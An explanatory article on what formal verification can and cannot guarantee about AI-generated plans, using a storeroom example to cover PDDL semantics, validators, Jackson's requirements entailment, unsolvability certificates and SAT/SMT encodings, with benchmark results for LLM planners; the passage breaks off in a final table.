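# What formal verification can guarantee about AI-generated plans, and how a wrong ontology defeats it

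## Plans, axioms and what a proof about a plan says

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A classical planning program searches a description of the world that somebody has written for it. A learned planner, a trained system such as a large language model (LLM) or a neural network that steers a robot, usually proposes a plan without such a search, and the plan can read well but contain an impossible or forbidden step. Formal verification can catch such steps. Engineers write down in logic what each action does and what must never happen, and a program then checks by fixed rules whether the plan obeys. The statements the program assumes without testing are its axioms. People write them, or nowadays another language model does, and they can be wrong about the world even when the plan passes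 every check that relies on them.

Plans from language models need checking. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models 50 tasks in plain language and checked every answer against a formal description that the models never saw. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a complete plan. The best result was 40% when the models acted step by step and one inapplicable action ended the attempt. One of the four was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, old model, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, used the newer GPT-5.6-Sol on 13 standard test domains. For 12 of them, they obtained programs that solve every task in the domain, along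 with machine-checked proofs that they do. Once a language model can write the proof as well as the plan, we need to know exactly what such a proof establishes.

### States, actions and plans

Much of the work on checking plans uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) ranks it as the most widely adopted of the classical planning languages that checks of LLM agents build on. PDDL splits a planning problem into a domain description and a problem description. The domain description lists the types of objects, the predicates (properties and relations, such as "is an acid" or "stands at") and the actions. The problem description names the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The same domain description can be used for many problems.

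Take a storeroom. Container c1 holds an acid and container c2 a base. Both stand at a dock, near two cabinets, k1 and k2. Somebody wants the dock cleared, and a safety rule forbids any cabinet to hold an acid and a base at the same time. There is one action, move(c,x,y), which takes container c from place x to place y:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?c - container ?x ?y - place)
  :precondition (at ?c ?x)
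  :effect (and (at ?c ?y) (not (at ?c ?x))))
```

The precondition is what must hold before the action can take place. Here, the container must be at x. The effect is what the action changes. The action adds the fact that the container is at y and deletes the fact that it is at x.

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The storeroom starts in

s₀ = { acid(c1), base(c2), cabinet(k1), cabinet(k2), at(c1,dock), at(c2,dock) }

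An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if *s* satisfies its precondition, and it then leads to the state

s′ = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

An action first removes the facts it deletes from the state, then puts in the facts it adds. The goal is a condition on the final state, here that neither at(c1,dock) nor at(c2,dock) holds. A plan is either a sequence of actions meant to turn the starting state into one that satisfies the goal, or a program that chooses such actions. Stein and colleagues work with the second kind.

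The types and predicates, with any axioms about them, form the storeroom's ontology. It contains only containers, places, acids, bases, cabinets and the relation of standing somewhere, so it doesn't include lids or fumes. The ontology and the preconditions and effects of the actions together make up the domain model.

Plan P puts the containers in separate cabinets: move(c1,dock,k1), then move(c2,dock,k2). Plan Q puts both in the first one: move(c1,dock,k1), then move(c2,dock,k1).

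| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Start | at(c1,dock), at(c2,dock) | at(c1,dock), at(c2,dock) |
| After the first move | at(c1,k1), at(c2,dock) | at(c1,k1), at(c2,dock) |
| After the second move | at(c1,k1), at(c2,k2) | at(c1,k1), at(c2,k1) |
| Dock clear at the end | yes | yes |
| Rule kept | yes | no |

*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011), which describes an extended version of the language, defines a plan as executable if every action is applicable when its turn comes, and as valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. Plan Q is valid by that definition. The precondition of move concerns only where the container stands, and the goal concerns only the dock, so chemistry has no bearing on whether the plan is valid.

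So the safety rule needs a place of its own in the formal text. Adding it to the goal would not be enough, since a goal binds only the last state. A plan that put both containers in k1 and then carried c2 on to k2 would end well and break the rule on the way. The rule has to hold in every state that the plan passes through:

for every cabinet k and all containers a and b, not (acid(a) ∧ base(b) ∧ at(a,k) ∧ at(b,k))

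Later versions of PDDL have a notation for conditions on the whole sequence of states. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) explains that software can translate these conditions into linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always or eventually, or compile them into an equivalent problem without constraints, which ordinary planners can solve. An engineer could also write the rule into the precondition of move, but the domain model would then not distinguish a forbidden move from an impossible one. Either way, the goal and the rule together are the specification, the formal statement of what a plan must achieve or avoid, which P satisfies and Q does not.

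### What nobody wrote down

PDDL follows the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the state counts as false. Since cabinet(dock) does not appear in s₀, the dock counts as not being a cabinet, so the acid and the base can start there side by side without breaking any rule.

Fox and Long point out that this convenience requires whoever writes the problem description to list every basic fact that holds, including both directions of any symmetric relation. Their own sample problem leaves out one such fact because of a spelling mistake. A truck in Rome with half a tank has to reach Paris, and every drive uses up one fuel level. The line that should make the road from Rome to Paris accessible to the truck spells the predicate "acessible". Read strictly, the description therefore doesn't let the truck use that road. The truck can get only as far as Berlin, where its tank is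 empty, so a problem that was meant to be easy has no solution.

A program that looks for undeclared predicates would catch that slip, but not a line the author forgot. If the author leaves base(c2) out of the storeroom's starting state, c2 is not a base in the model, so Plan Q satisfies the rule and a checker that works correctly will accept it.

Ontologies outside planning usually follow the open-world assumption, under which an unstated fact is unknown. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021) represents an open-world state as two sets, the facts known to be true and the facts known to be false, and any fact in neither set is unknown. With base(c2) missing, an open-world checker could prove neither that plan Q keeps the rule nor that it breaks it. That seems the better way for a safety check to fail, but a planner that must treat every unlisted fact as possibly true will often find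 no action it can safely take.

The two conventions can be combined, with some care. *Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics* (Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger, 2025) adds an ontology to planning tasks, whose axioms imply facts that are not listed explicitly. In the paper's example, a block is "blocked" if another block is on top of it, so "b1 is on b2" implies that b2 is blocked. Another axiom lets a block rest on only one other block at a time. A move that only adds "b1 is on b3" would therefore contradict "b1 is on b2", so the method removes the older fact automatically. It also records explicitly that b2 is a block, because this had followed only from the removed fact.

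The storeroom model has no axiom of that sort. Two containers and three places give six possible position facts, and so 2⁶ = 64 possible states, including some in which c1 is in both cabinets or nowhere. Only nine of the 64 put each container in exactly one place, and nothing in the domain model rules out the other 55. A plan's states stay among the nine only because s₀ is one of them and move deletes the old position when it adds a new one. If a careless author lists c1 both at the dock and in k1 in s₀, the plan starts in one of the other 55 states, and move no longer guarantees that c1 is in only one place.

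*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a convention for change called the STRIPS assumption, after an early planning program. Under this assumption, anything an action's effects do not mention stays as it was. Moving c1, for example, leaves c2 in its place and the acid still an acid. Like the closed-world assumption, the STRIPS assumption gives a definite meaning to what an author leaves out, but it applies to the description of an event rather than of a single moment.

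### Entailment, soundness and completeness

An interpretation gives the terms of a formal language a meaning, for example by specifying which things are containers and which pairs stand in the relation "at". A set of axioms entails a statement if the statement is true in every interpretation that makes all the axioms true. This definition leaves no room for exceptions or probabilities, which gives a proof its force. But axioms that contradict each other are true in no interpretation, so by the same definition they entail every statement, including the statement that plan Q keeps the rule. A proof therefore gives little assurance if nobody has checked that its axioms are consistent, meaning that at least one interpretation makes all of them true.

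A proof system is sound if the axioms entail everything it proves, and complete if it can prove everything the axioms entail. The same terms apply to a validator, a program that checks a finished plan against the domain model and reports whether every step is allowed and the plan reaches the goal. A sound validator accepts only valid plans, and a complete one accepts all of them. Soundness matters more for safety, because an incomplete validator merely rejects some valid plans.

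Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL, a widely used validator, accepted some incorrect plans and crashed on some correct ones. Another validator, INVAL, was written to stay close to the definitions of PDDL, but it ran forever on some correct inputs. Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore defined the meaning of part of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that checks proofs by fixed rules of inference, and proved their own validator correct against that definition. The definition makes the closed-world assumption explicit by adding to the state the negation of every fact that the state does not list. A plan is valid if the final state, with these negations added, entails the goal.

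Stein and colleagues use "complete" in another sense, to describe plans. Their complete plan is a program that solves every instance of a domain. They prove that, for every starting state and every goal that satisfy validity constraints supplied by the user, the program returns a plan whose steps are all applicable and which reaches the goal. In one of their domains, a man walks down a one-way path collecting spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut, and one constraint requires at least as many spanners as nuts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a shed with two spanners and three nuts. The proof is still valid, but anyone relying on it has to check that their own problem satisfies the constraints.

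### Jackson's entailment

Software engineers had met the same problem with ordinary programs. Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which engineers build, from the environment, the part of the world that the machine is supposed to affect. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. An environment assertion E describes what is true there however the machine behaves. A specification S lays down what the machine must do at the points where it touches the environment, such as switches and sensors. The requirement is within reach if

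E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S alone, without further knowledge of the environment. Jackson rejects the weaker reading "if E and S are true, then R is true" because it would be another assertion about the environment, which someone would have to check.

His main example is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The machine controls the motor switch, and a sensor at the floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below floor level and 0.25 inches above it. One of the environment assertions is that if the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car halts after another 8 inches. The specification can therefore be to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, and the car will stop 0.25 inches below the floor. If the brakes wear and the car coasts for 10 inches, it stops 1.75 inches above the floor. The software still meets its specification,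 and R still follows from E and S, but E is now false and passengers trip. Jackson attributes many reported failures of computer systems to errors of this general kind, in which the hardware works correctly and the software meets its specification, but the result can still be disastrous.

Jackson developed these ideas with Pamela Zave, who writes of the environment that, where requirements are concerned, "it is the only thing".

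The formula carries over to plans. Write D for the domain model together with the starting facts, π for the plan, G for the goal and N for the safety rule. A checker tries to establish

D, π ⊢ G ∧ N

The entailment holds for plan P but fails for plan Q, since D and Q together entail G and the negation of N. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) likewise treats a PDDL domain description as a set of axioms, and uses another theorem prover, Agda, to prove plans correct relative to that domain.

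The two formulas do not match exactly, because a step in a plan combines what Jackson separates. Jackson's S covers only what the machine does at its own switches, and E covers everything beyond them. The step move(c2,dock,k2) stands for a command to a robot or a worker, but in the domain model it also includes the result that c2 ends up in k2. The system controls whether it issues the command. The result is an assertion about the environment, and it can be as wrong as the figure for the coasting lift.

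### What the proof leaves open

Someone who calls a plan "verified safe" is usually claiming that the plan fits the model, that the model fits the world, and that the goal and the rule fit what people want. A proof of D, π ⊢ G ∧ N establishes only the first of these claims.

In 1987 Vladimir Lifschitz published a theorem that gives conditions under which an accepted plan will work when carried out. Its machine-checked form, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, pairs each action description with the change of state that the action actually brings about. The theorem assumes, first, that the starting description is true of the starting state, so every fact that the closed-world assumption treats as false must really be false. Second, it assumes that each action description is sound, meaning that whenever the precondition holds, the action can take place, and afterwards the added facts are true, the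 deleted facts are false and all other facts are unchanged. Under these assumptions, anyone who follows an accepted plan can complete it, and the final description will be true of the final state. The proof goes through the plan one action at a time, showing that if the state description is true before an action, the soundness of the action description ensures that the updated state description is true afterwards.

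The theorem therefore assumes that the model fits the world. For plan P, this means assuming that the container labelled c1 holds the acid, that no unlisted third container is already in cabinet k2, and that k2 is not locked. If k2 is locked, the move cannot take place even though c2 is at the dock and the precondition of move holds. The premise is then false, and the theorem guarantees nothing about this storeroom. A wrong model can also make the checker reject a harmless plan, as it will with plan Q if somebody mislabelled a bottle of water as a base.

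No further proof from the same axioms can close this gap, so somebody has to inspect the cabinet. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that proofs of program correctness cover only the model, not the world, and Fox and Long concede that "any model of physical systems makes simplifying assumptions". Jackson advises building descriptions on ground terms, which are words for things that people can recognise reliably.

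Inspecting the cabinet cannot show whether the goal is the right one. Suppose the dock must be clear because a delivery arrives at noon. The goal includes no deadline, so a plan that carries c1 back and forth between k1 and the dock forty times, and then finishes as P does, satisfies G and N as well as P does. An engineer can repair this, since PDDL2.1 has durations for actions and numerical measures for comparing plans, but only after someone notices that the deadline is missing. The rule has a gap too, since it lets the acid and the base stand together at the dock indefinitely because the dock is not a cabinet. The safety officer may have intended that, but the engineer has to ask her to find out.

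## Checking a finished plan step by step

A validator replays a finished plan inside the domain model. It first reads the domain description, the problem description and the plan, and checks that every action in the plan is defined and has arguments of the right types. It then sets the current state to s₀ and takes the actions in order. If an action's precondition does not hold in the current state, the validator stops and reports the step. Otherwise it applies the action's effect to get the new current state. A validator that handles safety rules also tests them in s₀ and after every action. When no actions are left, it tests whether the goal holds.

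For the two storeroom plans, the tests come out as follows:

| Test | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the starting state | holds | holds |
| Precondition of the first move: at(c1,dock) | holds | holds |
| Rule after the first move | holds | holds |
| Precondition of the second move: at(c2,dock) | holds | holds |
| Rule after the second move | holds | fails: k1 contains acid and base |
| Goal: dock clear | holds | not reached |
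| Verdict | accept | reject at step 2 |

Plan Q passes both precondition tests and fails only on the rule. A plan that began with move(c2,k1,k2) would fail at the first step, because c2 is not in k1.

The work of checking a plan grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. Finding a plan is much harder, because a domain with *n* basic facts has up to 2ⁿ states and a planner may have to search a large part of them. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) notes that planning is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all of them in a reasonable time. Checking can also take a while when a puzzle has only very long solutions, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves with ten discs.

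In practice, checking a plan is much faster than finding one. The validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich proved correct never took more than five seconds on a plan from the planning competitions, and in 23 of 27 domains it stayed below a tenth of a second. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave three leading classical planners up to 30 minutes for each of 360 newly generated tasks, and the strongest solved 234.

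### VAL and the verified validators

VAL grew out of the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced over 5,000 plans. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that they could write it only because the organisers had agreed on what counts as a valid plan. VAL has since become the standard validator. According to its web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, it supports actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, such as the level in a draining tank. PDDL3 can express conditions on the whole sequence of states, so an engineer can give VAL the storeroom rule directly.

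One of the bugs that Abdulaziz and Lammich found in VAL can make it mistake one fact for another. Suppose an action requires P(OA,OB) and the state contains only P(O,AOB). VAL treats the precondition as satisfied because both pairs of object names spell OAOB when run together. The competition benchmarks had not exposed this bug. VAL also crashed on 111 of the benchmark instances. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported their findings to the developers.

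Their own validator starts from a definition of "valid plan" that takes 50 lines in Isabelle/HOL, against 224 lines for the corresponding part of VAL. The definition refers to mathematical sets and cannot run as a program, so they replaced it in stages with algorithms and data structures, and proved at each stage that the answers stay the same. Isabelle then generated an executable program from the last stage. The final theorem establishes that the program is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid by the definition. The program runs at about the speed of VAL.

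However, it covers a smaller part of PDDL that excludes such conditions, so it would accept plan Q unless an engineer wrote the rule into the precondition of move separately for each container. The engineer would then have to trust that the rewritten precondition was correct.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extends the approach to plans whose actions take time and can overlap. Each action has a start, an end and a condition that must hold in between. For example, a lift may move only while its door stays shut. The validator sorts all starts and ends by time, adds a check of the in-between conditions wherever an action is under way, and replays the result like an ordinary plan. Two events at the same instant must not interfere, which means that neither may change a fact in the other's precondition or add a fact that the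 other deletes. The user of VAL must set a minimum gap between events, and VAL can reject a valid plan if the gap is too large. The verified validator calculates with exact fractions and needs no such setting. It gave the same verdict as VAL on every test and never took more than a second.

With a proof of this kind, nobody has to trust the validator's algorithms and data structures, but people still have to trust other things. They have to read the definition of a valid plan and agree that it captures what PDDL means. Abdulaziz and Lammich supported their definition with further theorems, for instance that a well-typed plan never leads to an ill-typed state. Isabelle also has to be sound. Only its small kernel can create theorems, so a bug in the much larger set of tools around the kernel leads to an error message, not a false theorem. The code generator, the compiler and the hardware have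 to work correctly. The parser, which turns the text files into the data that the theorem is about, has no proof. If it dropped the "not" in the effect of move, the containers would remain at the dock in the model after they had left it, and the theorem would hold for the altered domain instead of the one in the file.

### What acceptance guarantees

If all of this works and the validator tests the rule, acceptance means that, in the domain model and starting from s₀, every action is applicable when its turn comes, the rule holds at the start and after every action, and the goal holds at the end.

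If someone stops plan P after the first move, the storeroom therefore still obeys the rule in the model, although the dock is not yet clear. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a move, because the model has no state for it. The validator can't check, for example, whether a worker rests the base inside k1 on the way to k2. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a different starting state or to the same actions in a different order. The validator can't rule out a shorter or otherwise better plan, because it checks only the plan it is given.

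### When no plan exists

Some planning problems have no solution, and language models have been poor at recognising them. The systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, which were built on older models, recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes. When a planner does report that no plan exists, a validator has no steps to replay, so the planner has to supply some other evidence that the problem is unsolvable.

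In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert use a set of states to prove that no plan exists. The set must contain the starting state and no goal state, and no action may lead out of it. A plan would have to begin inside the set and end outside it, which is impossible. Their example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes but cannot pull them. Once a box is against an outer wall, the player can push it along the wall but not away from it, so the box cannot reach a target in the middle of the room.

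The storeroom has such a set too. Suppose the goal is for c1 to be in both cabinets at once. There are nine states in which each container is in exactly one place. They include s₀, none of them satisfies the goal, and move always leads from one of them to another. The certificate doesn't need to list them, because the formula "each container is in exactly one place" describes them all. The same formula would work for a thousand containers.

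Every unsolvable task has a certificate of this kind, because the set of all states reachable from the start qualifies. With suitable types of formula, a separate program can check a certificate in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the task, but the formula may be enormous. When Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to an existing planner, one version of the planner detected 212 unsolvable tasks and wrote certificates for 136 of them within the time and memory limits. The checker confirmed 123 of those.

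A similar argument can show that a plan is optimal, meaning that no other plan has a lower cost. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates that no plan costs less than a given bound. They use a property that relates each state to the cost so far. If every move in the storeroom costs 1, the property can be that the cost so far is at least the number of containers away from the dock. It holds at the start, when both numbers are zero. Each move adds 1 to the cost and takes at most one container away from the dock, so the property still holds. The goal requires two containers to be away from the dock, so no plan costs less than 2, and plan P, which costs 2, is optimal.

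*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) handles plans with durations by translating the planning problem into a network of state machines with clocks. Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle/HOL that if the problem has a plan, the network can reach a certain goal state. An ordinary, unverified model checker then explores the network and writes a certificate that the goal state is unreachable, and a verified program checks the certificate. Nobody has to trust the model checker, because the verified program will reject any incorrect certificate it produces. People still have to trust the parser and the program that expands action templates such as move(c,x,y) into one action for each combination of objects. The method proved 75 of 397 test problems unsolvable, compared with 146 for the best unverified tool tested, and ran out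 of time or memory on most of the others.

Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend this work to numerical quantities. Isabelle's kernel checks these lines exactly as it checks a person's, so the correctness of a proof step doesn't depend on who wrote it. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem. A certificate of unsolvability also applies only to the domain model, so the problem in Fox and Long's example, where the road to Paris is misspelled, would get a valid certificate.

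### A language model proposes and a validator decides

Checking a plan takes little computation, so a language model can guess plans and a validator can decide whether to accept them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) named this arrangement LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, and a set of programs called "critics" checks it. Hard critics such as VAL test correctness. Soft critics assess matters like style, and may be language models. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller sends the model a new prompt, which can range from "try again" to a full list of errors. Once all the hard critics accept a plan, the system returns it. People help write the domain model and complete the problem description at the beginning, but they don't take part in every round.

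Any plan the loop returns is as sound as the hard critics, but whether it returns one depends on the language model. In early experiments with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of tasks within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, where the planner has to stack blocks in a given order, and 70% in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% in "Mystery Blocksworld", the same domain with its meaningful names disguised, though the few plans it returned were still valid. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which tried the loop with OpenAI's o1, makes the general point that a poor generator may practically never produce a correct plan. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 79% of the time, but with a 0.1% chance this would fall to 1.5%.

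An unsound checker is also more dangerous in the loop than when it checks a single plan. The loop tries again after each rejection and stops at the first plan the checker accepts, whether that plan is valid or merely triggers a bug like the one with OAOB. When valid plans are rare, false acceptances can make up a large share of what the loop returns. I think this is the best practical reason to use a verified validator here, even if VAL's known bugs are obscure.

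Verma and colleagues instead used VAL to train a language model, with a two-phase method called PDDL-Instruct. In the first phase, the model is trained on correct and deliberately broken plans, with explanations of why each step is or isn't allowed. In the second, it writes out its own plans as sequences of state, action and next state. VAL checks every transition, and the training uses the results to improve first the reasoning and then the finished plans, for up to 15 rounds. VAL returned only "valid" or "invalid" in one version of the training, and the reason for each error in another. In the test, VAL scored the model's answers on 100 tasks per domain but gave it no feedback.

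| Model and domain | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on explained errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Blocksworld | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, Logistics | 11% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 6% | 69% | 78% |

Training on explained errors helped in every row of the table, and helped most where the names gave no clue. But a model trained this way doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is correct. Even in its best domain, Llama got six tasks in 100 wrong, and only running a validator at the time of use can identify them. The training also left out conditional effects and actions with durations.

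The newest models plan far better than earlier ones, even without special training. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools, and checked every answer with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234, so the claim in the LLM-Modulo paper's title that LLMs can't plan no longer holds for the strongest models. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, which would be tedious to check by hand.

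The results vary a good deal between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in the spanners-and-nuts domain but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where LAMA, an older classical planner, solved 34. The classical planners ran on a single processor core, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. It therefore often makes sense to try a classical planner first on a problem already written in PDDL, and the validator can check its plans in the same way.

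## Encoding a plan as constraints for a solver

A constraint solver can search for a plan itself, given the domain model, the starting state and the goal, whereas a validator needs a finished plan. In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed translating a planning problem into a formula of propositional logic, in which every variable is either true or false. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable and the values describe a plan. According to *Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021), the idea attracted little interest until 1996, when Kautz and Selman showed that better solvers and translations had made it competitive with other planning methods.

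### Facts with a time stamp

A propositional variable has only one value, but container c1 can be at the dock now and in a cabinet later. The encoding therefore has a separate variable for each fact at each time point. Two moves in the storeroom give three time points, 0, 1 and 2, so two containers and three places need 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 location variables. One of them is at(c1,k1)@1, which is true if c1 is in cabinet k1 after the first move. The contents of the containers never change, so they need no variables. Each possible move also has a variable at each step, such as move(c1,dock,k1)@0.

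The domain model, the rule and the goal become constraints on these variables:

| Kind of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Start | at(c1,dock)@0 ∧ ¬at(c1,k1)@0 |
| Precondition | move(c1,dock,k1)@0 → at(c1,dock)@0 |
| Effect | move(c1,dock,k1)@0 → at(c1,k1)@1 ∧ ¬at(c1,dock)@1 |
| Unchanged facts | at(c1,dock)@0 ∧ ¬at(c1,dock)@1 → move(c1,dock,k1)@0 ∨ move(c1,dock,k2)@0 |
| One move at a time | ¬(move(c1,dock,k1)@0 ∧ move(c1,dock,k2)@0) |
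| Safety rule | ¬(at(c1,k1)@1 ∧ at(c2,k1)@1) |
| Goal | ¬at(c1,dock)@2 ∧ ¬at(c2,dock)@2 |

The constraints on unchanged facts, known as frame axioms, express the STRIPS assumption. If c1 was at the dock and no longer is, some move must have taken it away. Without frame axioms, the solver could reach the goal with a plan in which both containers vanish from the dock without being moved. Without the constraint on simultaneous moves, it could send c1 to both cabinets at once.

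The 18 location variables have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of values, and only four of these satisfy all the constraints. They correspond to the two ways of dividing the containers between the cabinets, each in two possible orders. Plan P is one of the four:

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at(c1,dock) | true | false | false |
| at(c1,k1) | false | true | true |
| at(c1,k2) | false | false | false |
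| at(c2,dock) | true | true | false |
| at(c2,k1) | false | false | false |
| at(c2,k2) | false | false | true |

Plan Q is not among them, because it breaks the rule at time 2. In general, as Rintanen shows for a similar encoding, the formula for *t* steps is satisfiable if and only if some sequence of *t* actions leads from the starting state to the goal.

The number of steps a plan needs usually isn't known in advance, so the standard procedure tests a formula for 0 steps, then 1, then 2, and so on until one is satisfiable. This finds a shortest plan, but the solver often spends most of its time proving that the last few lengths are too short. Rintanen describes an alternative that works on many lengths at once, giving each a fixed fraction of the time spent on the one before. With a fraction of 0.8, this takes at most five times as long as the standard procedure and can be far faster,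 though the plan may be longer than necessary.

Another way to save time is to let independent actions share a step. Both containers can then leave the dock at once, and plan P needs only two time points. But sharing a step can hide a violation of the safety rule. Suppose c1 is in k1 and c2 is in k2, and they swap places in a single step. The rule holds before and after the swap, but a worker who carries one container at a time will put the acid and the base in the same cabinet halfway through. An encoding with parallel steps therefore needs an extra constraint that forbids such swaps.

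### Searching for a violation

The same formula can test a plan instead of finding one. The engineer fixes the moves and replaces the rule with its negation, so the solver searches for a time point at which the rule fails. For plan Q, the solver finds one, and the values it returns are a counterexample. For plan P, the formula is unsatisfiable, so P never breaks the rule in the model.

A validator could have reported the same thing by replaying the two plans. The solver is more useful when part of the situation is unknown. Suppose a third container, c3, holds a base and may start at the dock, in k1, or in k2. The engineer leaves its starting place unspecified, and the solver searches for one that makes plan P fail. It finds k1, because the first move puts c1's acid in the same place as c3's base. If the formula had been unsatisfiable, plan P would have been safe for all three starting places.

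### When no values fit

If we return to two containers and remove cabinet k2, twelve location variables remain, and the formula for finding a plan is unsatisfiable. This is because both containers have to leave the dock, k1 is the only other place, and they are not allowed to share it.

Many solvers can also return an unsat core, a set of constraints from the formula that contradict each other on their own. The engineer labels the constraints beforehand, and the solver returns the core as a list of labels. In this example, one core consists of the goal, the rule for k1 at time 2, the two facts that place the containers at the dock at time 0, the effects of the moves and the frame axioms. The contradiction does not depend on the preconditions.

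The starting facts belong in the core because nothing in the domain model requires a container to be anywhere. If at(c1,dock)@0 were missing, the solver could satisfy the goal by leaving c1 out of the storeroom. k2 isn't in the core because it is no longer in the formula, so only someone who knows the storeroom will think of bringing in another cabinet. Dropping the rule would also remove the contradiction, and nothing in the core favors either repair.

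The result covers only plans of up to two moves, which is enough here. The rule permits three arrangements: both containers at the dock, only c1 in k1, or only c2 in k1. A shortest plan never returns to an earlier arrangement, so it has at most two moves. Since no plan that short succeeds, longer plans can't succeed either. With *n* basic facts, however, a shortest plan can in principle have up to 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is usually far too many to test. An unsatisfiable formula then rules out only plans up to the chosen length, whereas a certificate like those of Eriksson and colleagues covers every length.

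An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables, so the encoding can include the storeroom's missing deadline. If each move takes four minutes and work starts at 11:55, two moves end no earlier than 12:03. With a deadline of noon, the formula is unsatisfiable even when both cabinets are available, and the core contains the deadline but not the safety rule.

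### Language models that write constraints

*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha et al., 2023) combines GPT-4 and several older OpenAI models with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Its loop, borrowed from program synthesis, works like LLM-Modulo with Z3 as the critic. In one Blocksworld problem, the language model proposed picking up block b2 from the table at step 5, although b2 was on top of b3. Z3 found the first five steps impossible, and the next prompt ruled out every plan that started with them. The model's next plan took b2 off b3 first, and Z3 accepted it.

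GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 random problems with three blocks but only 2 of 20 at the largest size. The text gives this size as ten blocks, but the list of runs stops at six. These results are mainly of historical interest, since newer models plan far better, and VAL could also have found the bad step. GPT-4 also wrote the Z3 constraints from English descriptions, which was more novel.

That translation can itself introduce errors. In the printed code for picking up a block, the condition meant to keep all *other* blocks unchanged also covers the picked-up block. Read literally, the code requires the block to enter the hand and also requires its in-hand status to stay the same. Because these requirements contradict each other, a check that looks for a way to carry out the plan would reject every plan that picks up a block, while a check that looks for a violation would find none and accept them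 all. Jha and colleagues presumably ran different code, since their loop accepted some of these plans and rejected others.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, left the planning to the Z3 solver. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests for trips within the United States, with a database of 312 cities and about 3.8 million flights. A typical request is for a five-day trip to two cities in Minnesota for three people, with a budget of $7,900 and accommodation that allows parties. A language model, given three worked examples, broke each request into steps and wrote code for each step. The code looked up flights, restaurants and accommodation, and passed the constraints to Z3.

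When Claude 3 Opus wrote the code, 93.9% of 1,000 test requests ended in a plan that met every requirement. GPT-4 reached 4.4% when it wrote the plans itself from the same information, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 10% on a smaller set of 180. An LLM-Modulo loop with o1-preview had reached 65%. In the runs that Hao and colleagues timed, an answer took about four minutes on average. Z3 took 38 seconds of that, and writing code took most of the rest.

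Some requests are impossible, and here the system used unsat cores. In one case the core pointed to the first flight. The language model looked up the connections, found no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, and suggested another destination. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests, with simulated users who accepted every suggestion or refused to give up one particular wish. The first two versions below had up to ten rounds to arrive at a feasible trip. The version without a solver made all its suggestions in a single round:

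| Version | Requests made feasible |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% |
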